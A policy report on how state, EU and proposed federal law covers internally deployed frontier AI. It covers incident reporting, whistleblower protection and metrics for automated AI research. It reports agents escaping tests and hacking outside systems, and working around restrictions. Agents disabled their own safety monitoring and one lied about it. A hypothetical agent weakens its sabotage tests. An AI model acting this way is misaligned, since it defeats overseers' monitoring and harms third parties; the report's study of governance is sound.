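New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher than SB 53 but now closely resembles it. The original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million, and $3 million for repeat violations.

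New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties on internal use as California's law, and its definition of a critical safety incident is nearly the same too. It is stricter in a few ways. A company can't change the schedule for its internal-use summaries unless a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services agrees. It must report an incident within 72 hours of either determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so, which means it can't extend the deadline by putting off its conclusion. Every large developer must also register with the office, which can write further reporting rules without new legislation.

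New York's law is weaker in other respects. It lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections, and it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It might not cover a model that a company trained and used entirely in California, though giving the company's New York office access could be enough for the law to apply.

The amendment also postponed the law's effective date from March 2026, 90 days after signing, to 1 January 2027. The law therefore did not apply to any of the incidents of 2026.

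Illinois has enacted a law similar to California's and New York's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The federal government could still undo some of these state requirements. IAPP reports that a White House executive order, issued shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, is meant to limit the effect of state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override one, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where it conflicts with federal law. California also allows companies to follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own if the state's Office of Emergency Services has approved the federal standard as at least as strict.

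In November 2026 California was still working out how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), advised the state on questions such as which companies to cover and how much detail to expect in their frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues favour the act's general approach, which lets companies design their own precautions and has government check the results, but they consider it a first step. They write that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

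### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is not explicit about whether it covers internal deployment. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) sets out the arguments on both sides and leans towards the view that it does.

The Act distinguishes a trained model from a system, which adds the interface, tools and permissions that let the model act. It applies to a company that "places on the market" a system or a general-purpose model, which ordinarily means making it available commercially in the EU for the first time, even free of charge. It also applies to a company that "puts into service" a system, which the Act defines to include supplying one "for own use in the Union". An AI company that gives its staff in Paris a coding agent it built therefore seems to have put a system into service.

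But the duties that matter most here, on assessing and reducing systemic risk, belong to providers of general-purpose *models*, and the Act doesn't use the term "putting into service" for models. Pistillo's best answer is Recital 97, in the Act's preamble. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market when the company that built it includes it in its own system and puts that system into service. A research agent needs access to code, computing power and other tools, so almost any model doing serious internal work will be part of a system. Kwon and Casper rely on the same argument.

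Pistillo also considers a bolder reading, under which a company places a model on the market by using it in its own business. The European Commission's guidelines give this reading some support, because their examples of placing a model on the market include one "used for internal processes". But Pistillo doubts that this is the natural meaning of the words, and the reading would leave very little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

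The best counter-argument also comes from Recital 97, in a sentence that Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. It states that the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Recitals can help a court interpret a law but can't override its articles, which doesn't help Pistillo much because the case for coverage depends on the same recital.

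A regulator would probably have to argue that automated research is essential to the company's products. That argument is plausible when agents write most of the code for the next commercial model. The company could reply that its researchers would have produced the model anyway, only more slowly, so the agents were useful but not essential. A court could reject this reply, but the word "essential" leaves room for it.

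### The research exemption

A company might also claim that its internal agents are exempt because they do research. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development on a system or model before a company puts it into service or places it on the market. Pistillo reads this exemption as covering the work of building an agent, but not the work the agent does once staff are using it.

A separate exemption covers a system or model if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which a company built it and began using it. A general-purpose model that also drafts emails and answers customers' questions has more than one purpose, so it seems to fall outside the exemption. The preamble also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the system is put into service.

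The Act doesn't define scientific or product-oriented research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, work on less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions counts as scientific, and scaling up production in a pilot plant counts as product-oriented. In AI, training a small, deliberately deceptive model to study deception would be scientific, while making the company's chips run training jobs more efficiently would be product-oriented. Most automated AI research inside a company looks product-oriented, since it aims to produce a better model to sell.

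The comparison has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but plainly scientific, so size can't determine whether a project counts as scientific research. Purpose is not a much clearer test, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product. A court could also look to the EU's data protection law, whose preamble interprets scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. Under that reading, much of what AI companies do would count as scientific.

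Even so, a company would have to show that science was the *sole* purpose. It might try by building a research system around a general-purpose model. Pistillo thinks it is unclear whether the exemption would apply if the system was built only for research but the model inside it was not, because the exemption covers "AI systems or AI models".

Geography is also a problem for European regulators, because many of the people using these agents work in the United States and the rule about own use applies to use "in the Union". The Act does cover foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs a research agent abroad and shares the results with its European staff. But a company could avoid this coverage by keeping the results out of the EU.

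### What Europe's Code of Practice adds

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It covers internal use more fully than the Act does. It lists a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and signatories must evaluate their models for this ability. A signatory's report on a model must describe how the company uses it to develop or oversee other models. The company must also outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with help from other AI.

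The Code applies over a model's whole life, including development before release. A company that intends to sell a model in Europe therefore has to manage the model's systemic risk even while only its own staff are using it. It is unclear whether the Code covers models that never go on sale, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

Kwon and Casper expect European regulators to see mainly the company's general safety framework when a model is deployed only internally. Regulators would not get the detailed Model Report, because that is due only when a company places a model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with Kwon and Casper's own reading of Recital 97, under which most internally deployed models count as placed on the market. If that reading is right, the detailed report is due for those models too. The dispute over scope therefore determines whether regulators receive test results or only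 a description of company policy.

### The proposed federal act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to look for, among other things, "scheming behavior" and loss of control. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights if the department asked for them, which is far more than any state law requires.

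The bill's main sanction, though, is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and the bill defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company using a model only for its own research might well be required to take part, but could ignore that requirement for years without triggering the ban. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

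| Law | What triggers its fullest report or control | What a never-released model can trigger | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Giving a third party the model to use | A published framework covering internal risk, confidential summaries, and incident reports within 15 days | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Giving a third party the model to use | The same, with 72 hours for incident reports, if the model operates partly in New York | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
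| AI Act and Code of Practice, EU | Placing a model on the EU market | Possibly everything, if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market | In force for general-purpose models |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, US | Giving anyone outside the company access | A duty to hand over material on request, with no effective sanction | Proposed |

### Three gaps

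Kwon and Casper find three weaknesses in all four of these frameworks. One is unclear scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, which could refer to how many staff use the model, how many hours they use it or how much the company relies on the results.

Anthropic's account of developing Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo quotes, shows why it is hard to pick a date when internal use becomes extensive. Late in training, the company gave its staff several successive versions of the model for provisional use, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". Kwon and Casper suggest that lawmakers could instead base duties on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Regulators would find that difficult to verify. A fixed limit on the computing power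 spent running a model would be easier to check, but a model can use a great deal of computing power on harmless work.

The second gap is that a company assesses a model at one moment but keeps changing it. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January. Throughout February, engineers train the model further each day, give it new tools and connect it to other systems. By March it can do much more, but no single change was large enough to require a new assessment. The company may also turn one assessed model into several, each adapted to a different job.

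The EU's Code handles this better than the American laws because it names events that should prompt an updated report, such as giving a model more tools or more computing power to run on. But the company decides whether a change is "material" and could judge each small step immaterial. The state laws likewise let a company set its own test for when it has modified a model enough to owe a new disclosure. The regular summaries under those laws may come too late. Pistillo cites METR's estimate that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, less than the usual three months between summaries.

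The last gap is that regulators often need to know about a model before they can ask about it. The proposed federal act would let officials demand a model's weights, but only from a company they already knew was covered. New York's register partly solves this by identifying which companies the state should ask, but it won't list the models those companies use internally.

Regulators in other industries depend less on the companies they oversee. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit detailed plans before clinical trials. AI is harder to inspect in some ways, because a regulator would need staff who understood the experiments and a secure place to keep what they learned. Those are reasons to build up the regulator's abilities first, but they don't explain why the state laws leave out something as simple as a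 confidential list of each company's most capable internal models.

### The incidents of 2026

AI agents caused several incidents in 2026 that tested these rules. In one, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. California decided that this didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The decision is unsurprising because, under the act's definitions, a hack that injures nobody and costs less than a billion dollars is a critical safety incident only if the model also deceived its own developer. The models' testing status made no difference.

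Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. OpenAI had opposed even SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the state's framework to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

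In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Probably neither the 15-day nor the 72-hour deadline applied, though three months is far longer than both. New York's law had not yet taken effect, and a breach with minor effects is not a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, whether OpenAI was testing the agent or using it for real work. Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have owed its report to California. SB 53 lets the state share such reports with its own legislature, governor and agencies and with the federal government, but doesn't mention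 foreign governments. The EU's Code requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches to European regulators, even when the breaches involve unreleased models. None of these rules gave Australia a right to hear from OpenAI directly.

Anthropic's case more clearly involves internal deployment. In October the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If the company's description is accurate, SB 53 didn't require it to report these actions as critical safety incidents, although some could have appeared in its confidential summaries.

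In one of the cases, from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a police website in Philadelphia. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". SB 53 might not have helped even with a much lower threshold for harm, because its 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the company discovers an incident, which gives a company that monitors its agents poorly more time. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, and may have been trained with too little computing power for the act to cover it.

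OpenAI's disclosure of 20 October came closest to meeting California's definition. It described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. Under SB 53, a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring can trigger a report before anyone is hurt.

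Still, OpenAI could reasonably argue that it owed no report. SB 53 refers to deception used to subvert monitoring, whereas the agent seems to have lied after it weakened the monitoring. The act also requires the behaviour to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI said the behaviour might have been "benign" over-persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. A company without a satisfying explanation is a poor judge of whether the risk has gone up, but under SB 53 it makes the first decision about whether to tell the state.

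A lower reporting threshold would bring in more trivial reports for the Office of Emergency Services to sort through, but the numbers so far look manageable. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune. Requiring companies to report whenever an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission would have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, without anyone having to decide whether either was nearly a catastrophe.

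Because incident reports are confidential, people outside the state government can't easily tell whether OpenAI filed one about the weakened monitoring. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first annual report should give some idea of whether companies have reported any incidents.

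## Protection for employees who report risks

California officials learn of an incident at an AI company only if the company reports it or somebody speaks up. Because outsiders don't use an unreleased model, the company's staff may be the only people who know that an agent switched off a monitor, or that human experts have stopped reading most of the code it writes. Laws that bar companies from punishing staff who report such facts cost a government little. Unlike disclosure rules, they also don't require officials to guess in advance which questions to ask.

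### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws differ in whom they cover, what those people may report, whom they may tell and what they can recover if their employer retaliates. A law that covers only employees leaves out the contractors whom AI companies often hire to attack their models to find weaknesses. Someone who is protected when reporting to a regulator may not be protected when talking to a newspaper. A right to sue gives little protection to someone who stands to lose more than a court would award.

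For internal models, the hardest choice is which reports to protect. Most American employers may fire staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield, a hypothetical company whose agent Tern writes training code, finds that Tern has rewritten the next model's sabotage tests and made them easier to pass. Her managers think the change is harmless and want to stay on schedule, but she fears that Larkfield is about to hand its research to a model nobody has properly checked. She warns a state official, and Larkfield fires her. No law specifies how hard an AI company's sabotage tests must be, so she has reported a danger but no offence, and California's general whistleblower law wouldn't protect her.

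OpenAI models escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that person, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. New York is an exception among the states. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, New York's general whistleblower law protects contractors as well as employees and covers warnings of significant harm to even one person.

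### OpenAI's exit agreements

This gap in the law became a public issue in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, risking nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. The letter, which LawAI quotes, called ordinary protections insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

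OpenAI whistleblowers also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate the company's agreements. They alleged that OpenAI had illegally barred staff from warning regulators, according to a Washington Post story excerpted by Learning Ecosystems. Unlike any AI regulator, the SEC already had a rule against contracts that silence whistleblowers.

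### SB 53's two levels of protection

California's SB 53 gives some employees more protection than others. Any employee may report a breach of the law, including SB 53 itself, to a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, or a government agency. This means staff can now report a large developer that breaks the promises in its safety framework or misdescribes its precautions. It also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

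Only "covered employees" may report a danger that involves no violation of law. The act defines them as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must be specific and substantial, and must come from a risk above the act's catastrophe threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

Larkfield's engineer would have trouble with both conditions. LawAI thinks the definition probably covers most people whose work relates to AI safety, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls it quite narrow. Someone who maintains training code might or might not be covered. The engineer would also need reasonable cause to believe that easier tests could lead to a disaster on that scale, but she knows only that the tests have become easier. She might do better to look for a promise in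 Larkfield's framework that Tern had broken.

SB 53 also leaves out some dangers in which a person directs the model. LawAI points out that a cyberattack of any size doesn't count as a catastrophic risk if a human directs the model to carry it out. The attack would still be a crime, so any employee could report it on that ground. But Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which an executive uses an obedient model to gain power. It begins with persuasive writing and complicated plans, and a witness might see much of this before anyone broke the law.

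San Francisco Public Press reports in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that early drafts of the law were broader, covering contractors as well as employees, and that the bill's sponsor later said he couldn't recall key details of the last-minute changes.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The employee gets monthly updates on the company's response, and the board hears about reports every quarter. This could help a great deal when a middle manager withholds bad news. But LawAI notes that nothing explicitly stops the company from trying to work out who made a report. An employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her concern. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore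 use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company demotes her.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* describes the AI safety violations that employees can report as breaches of law or *intentional* breaches of OpenAI's policies. This description leaves out lawful dangers that nobody intended, although the policy also invites reports of misconduct that it doesn't list. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, advises staff to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern.

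If a company retaliates, an employee can sue for damages and seek an injunction. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (SB 53) also lets a court award her legal fees if she wins. LawAI puts the official penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaches of the bill's other duties.

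Employees may not know whether the act covers their company, and a cautious employee would want to know before speaking up. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. The list has probably grown since. Much therefore depends on how the state interprets the law, as Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide for California lawyers, interprets the law broadly and says it protects reports of "emergent capabilities" that could cause large-scale harm.

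### Europe's directive and reporting channel

The European Union adopted a general whistleblower directive in 2019, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, trainees, volunteers and shareholders as well as employees. Unlike SB 53, it also protects relatives who might face retaliation for a report. LawAI thinks this omission from SB 53 could strongly discourage reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI.

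The directive treats conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if the conduct is technically lawful. It also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when they have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even then. The employee in *AI 2027* who leaks the Agent-4 memo to the *New York Times* would therefore have a better legal position in the EU than in California.

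In November 2025 the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports. The EU Whistleblower Directive's protection for people who report breaches of the Act took effect in August 2026. Both are less useful for internal models than for products, because it is unsettled whether the Act covers internal deployment. If a court held that it didn't, staff might have no breach to report. Many of the relevant employees also work in California. They can report to the AI Office, but European law probably wouldn't stop an American company from dismissing them.

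### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI; or
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

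Employees need only a reasonable belief to be protected, and they may tell their managers, regulators, law enforcement or any member of Congress. This fits Larkfield's engineer much better, since her complaint is that her managers won't respond. She would still have to explain the specific danger. The clause on theft would also help in cases of stolen model weights, which SB 53's incident rules mostly don't cover.

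The bill uses the same procedure as the law that protects airline workers who report safety problems. A worker first complains to the Department of Labor, and can go to federal court and ask for a jury if the department hasn't decided within 180 days. If she wins, she gets her job back, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. No contract can waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

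| Rule | Who may report | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, all staff | Employees | A breach of law, including SB 53 | Managers, colleagues who can investigate, government agencies |
| California, covered employees | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Also a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Managers, covered colleagues who can investigate, the attorney general, federal authorities |
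| EU directive | Employees, contractors, trainees, volunteers, shareholders | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | The company, the authorities and, in some circumstances, the public |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal AI-related law, a security lapse, or a failure to respond to a danger | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |

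Sayidali and colleagues think the bill is the strongest proposal so far but want three changes. The bill would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against someone who has already reported a danger, but it wouldn't punish a company for imposing the agreement. They cite the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that sweeping agreements deter people from reporting even when no court would enforce them, because staff don't know the agreements are unenforceable. California's SB 53 goes further by banning contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports.

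They also want the bill to protect unpaid outside testers, whose access a company can cut off when they find something inconvenient, and to state that taking away equity counts as retaliation. Much of an AI researcher's pay may be in shares of a private company, which are hard to sell without the company's help. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year and holds $2 million in shares. Her employer fires her for reporting a risk and cancels the shares, and she wins her case a year later. Double back pay gives her $600,000, but she would have had $2.3 million in salary and shares if she had kept quiet. Unless the court also compensates her for the shares, she ends up $1.7 million worse off, before interest. The bill's wording might cover the shares, but she would have to decide whether to report without knowing if it did.

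The bill has made little progress on its own. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no action beyond its referral to a Senate committee on the day Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it. Twenty-two groups had written to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. Also in June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding contractors, but the original bill already included them. As of mid-October, the House had passed its defence bill but the Senate had only a committee version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, so the amendment was not yet law. A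 broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower clauses.

### Whether protection produces reports

The public can't yet tell how often staff have used SB 53's reporting channels. *CA SB53* exempts their reports from public records requests. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the attorney general to publish anonymised totals each year from 1 January 2027. A low total would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that little was wrong, that few employees qualified for protection, or that they were afraid to report.

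In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It isn't known whether any employee's report contributed. LawAI had worried that the attorney general had no clear mandate to act on a report of danger when nobody had broken the law. The lawsuit doesn't settle that, because it alleges wrongdoing, but it shows that employees would be reporting to an official willing to sue an AI company over how it tests its models.

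Some employees have lost their jobs after raising concerns internally. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a California lawsuit by an engineer who says xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. These disputes don't establish retaliation, and both concern products rather than internal models. But colleagues who hear about them may keep quiet even if the dismissals weren't retaliatory.

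Finance has a longer record. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* credits whistleblower tips with nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of the money that the United States recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023. The firm represents whistleblowers, but the figure comes from Justice Department statistics. It is good evidence that insiders can reveal wrongdoing that officials would otherwise miss. It is weaker evidence for the AI bill, because people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers. The AI bill offers no such awards, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* acknowledges. A warning that prevents an accident also usually leaves no money to recover.

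The SEC's experience is more useful on silencing agreements. Imposing one violates the agency's Rule 21F-17, even if nobody has tried to speak. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, including one with an $18 million penalty, which is 1,800 times California's maximum fine for a single act of retaliation. Even so, Sayidali and colleagues write that companies keep using these agreements because they are still effective.

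Aviation may offer the closest comparison for reporting dangers that break no law. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, which gives pilots a reason to report their own mistakes. A similar system could be useful at AI companies, where an engineer who gave an agent too many permissions may be the only person who knows why it misbehaved. Removing names protects pilots quite well because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, but it wouldn't hide the identity of one of the twelve people at Larkfield who can grant Tern an exception.

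### Support and objections

Whistleblower protection has support from people who otherwise disagree about much of AI policy. Kokotajlo and Dean Ball took opposite sides on SB 1047, but they wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation that its protections for people who report lawbreaking or extreme risks "ended up reasonably close to the ideal". Narayanan and Kapoor also favour stronger protection. The federal bill fits their diffusion view because it covers the *use* of AI and applies to almost any employer, not only to AI developers. A nurse who reported that her hospital was ignoring the dangers of a sepsis predictor could have a claim under the bill, but SB 53's special protections wouldn't cover her.

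A company could reasonably object that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for a field in which experts disagree about whether some dangers exist. An employee who thinks all frontier research is reckless might feel entitled to report every training run, and officials without much technical knowledge would have to sort through the complaints. The best reply is that federal agencies have worked under the same standard for decades. The word "specific" also narrows what qualifies. Larkfield's engineer can point to particular tests that changed, not just a general fear of AI.

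One objection is that if staff may take their concerns to the government, executives may tell fewer of them what is going on, and safety researchers are the likeliest to lose access. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain pushes out employees who might blow the whistle. A law against retaliation can help someone who was fired for reporting a risk, but it can do little for someone who was never given the information. Whistleblower protection therefore works best alongside rules that require companies to keep records and show them to outsiders.

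### Secrets and shrinking teams

Employees who report a danger may also have to reveal trade secrets. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose them in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't cover reports of dangers that are legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help by overriding confidentiality agreements, but it covers only a "lawful act" of providing information. If the government classified a company's research, an employee who described it to a member of Congress outside the approved channels might commit a crime and so lose the bill's protection.

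Secrecy also makes employees who report risks easier to identify. In an AI Futures Project essay arguing against secret AGI, Kokotajlo expects a company's security team to want AI's help in monitoring the network and working out which employees might be leaking. If only ten people know about a test result, the company may be able to identify who reported it even without AI.

Automated research also leaves fewer human witnesses. The agents' logs could still contain the evidence, but someone has to read them. Kokotajlo asks whether an AI should warn the public or the government if it finds that its developers have corrupted it. Such warnings might replace some of the lost witnesses, but a company would have trouble telling a justified warning from a misaligned model's attempt to remove its overseers. The laws and bills described here protect people and would not stop a company from retraining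 a model that gave such a warning.

Kokotajlo worries that an informed president would treat a whistleblower as a traitor, which affects where reports should go. He expects the White House to be able to suppress or discredit a report, and doubts that any other part of the government could shut a project down without the president's approval. Under the federal bill, a worker's retaliation claim starts with the secretary of labor, who answers to the president. The worker may have to wait 180 days before going to court, a very long time during an intelligence explosion. But the bill also protects reports to any member of Congress, including those in the opposing party. California's attorney general doesn't answer to the president either, which is a good reason to keep the state's channel open even if Congress creates a federal one.

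## How governments could track automated AI research

Employees can warn officials about a particular danger, but few can see how much a whole company's research has sped up. To track this, a government needs regular information, the legal authority to demand it, and staff who can interpret it. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. A private version of the same report put the company's central estimate just below a twofold speedup, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

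Anthropic chose to share the private version of its report with METR, a nonprofit, which therefore knew more than officials who saw only the public version. METR used Anthropic's figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It had the staff to do this analysis, but it couldn't have demanded the report or published the figures without Anthropic's consent.

### Indicators of automation

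In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 metrics that companies could track. The metrics cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work. Oversight here means understanding the research and exercising informed control over it, for instance by checking AI-written code for errors. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the oversight that research needs minus the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and researchers who write less code have more time to check it. It could also widen the gap if agents produce far more code and the company employs fewer people who understand it.

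Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) made a similar list in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a paper for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Their list includes the computing power spent on experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. They drew on work by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and cite its January 2026 report, "When AI Builds AI", for the observation that each new generation of models has taken over research tasks from people.

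The share of computing power that a company gives to internal use is one of the easier indicators to collect. If agents take over research, the company will run more copies of its models internally. Chan and colleagues would also track computing power as a share of all research spending, since it would replace spending on salaries. But both figures can rise for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $8 billion a year on computing power for research and $2 billion on researchers. If it doubles the computing power to train a bigger model, the share rises from 80% to 89%, even though AI has not taken over any of the work. Failing to detect real automation would be more dangerous. If engineers halve the cost of running a model, agents can do twice as much research while the share stays the same.

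The time agents work without supervision seems like a more direct measure, but an agent that ran for 41 hours may have been stuck for 35 of them. Clock time can also understate what an agent did, since a fast agent may finish a person's week of work in an hour. METR avoids this problem by measuring tasks by how long they would take a person. Fist and colleagues note that, on this measure, the length of tasks that models can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. A company could lower its figure by splitting one long job into ten short ones and having an employee click "approve" between them.

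Chan and colleagues also suggest collecting a list of what AI systems are allowed to do with different levels of human approval, including none. The list would show agents' permissions rather than their actual behavior, but together with records of how often staff intervene, it would give a regulator some idea of how close a company is to the closed research loop that Narayanan thinks is worth regulating.

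The share of training-code changes that a human expert reviews can stay the same while the reviews get worse. At Larkfield, the invented company, experts read 70% of 4,000 changes in a quarter. If Tern made 8,000 changes the next quarter and the same experts still read 70%, they would have half as long for each. Careful reading matters because automatic tests can miss problems that experts would catch. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

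A company could test whether review works by rechecking a sample of finished work and counting the defects separately for work that people checked closely and work they hardly checked. It could also tell a model to sabotage experiments in a sealed copy of its research systems and count how often the monitors caught it. Chan and colleagues caution that this second test measures only the monitors. It can't show whether a model would attempt sabotage without being told to, and the sealed copy may differ from the real systems.

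Staff surveys are easy to run, and Chan and colleagues like them partly because they could show whether AI is helping safety teams less than the teams that make models more capable. But they are poor evidence of overall speed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the framing was a problem. METR's previous research had also found that people answer such questions badly.

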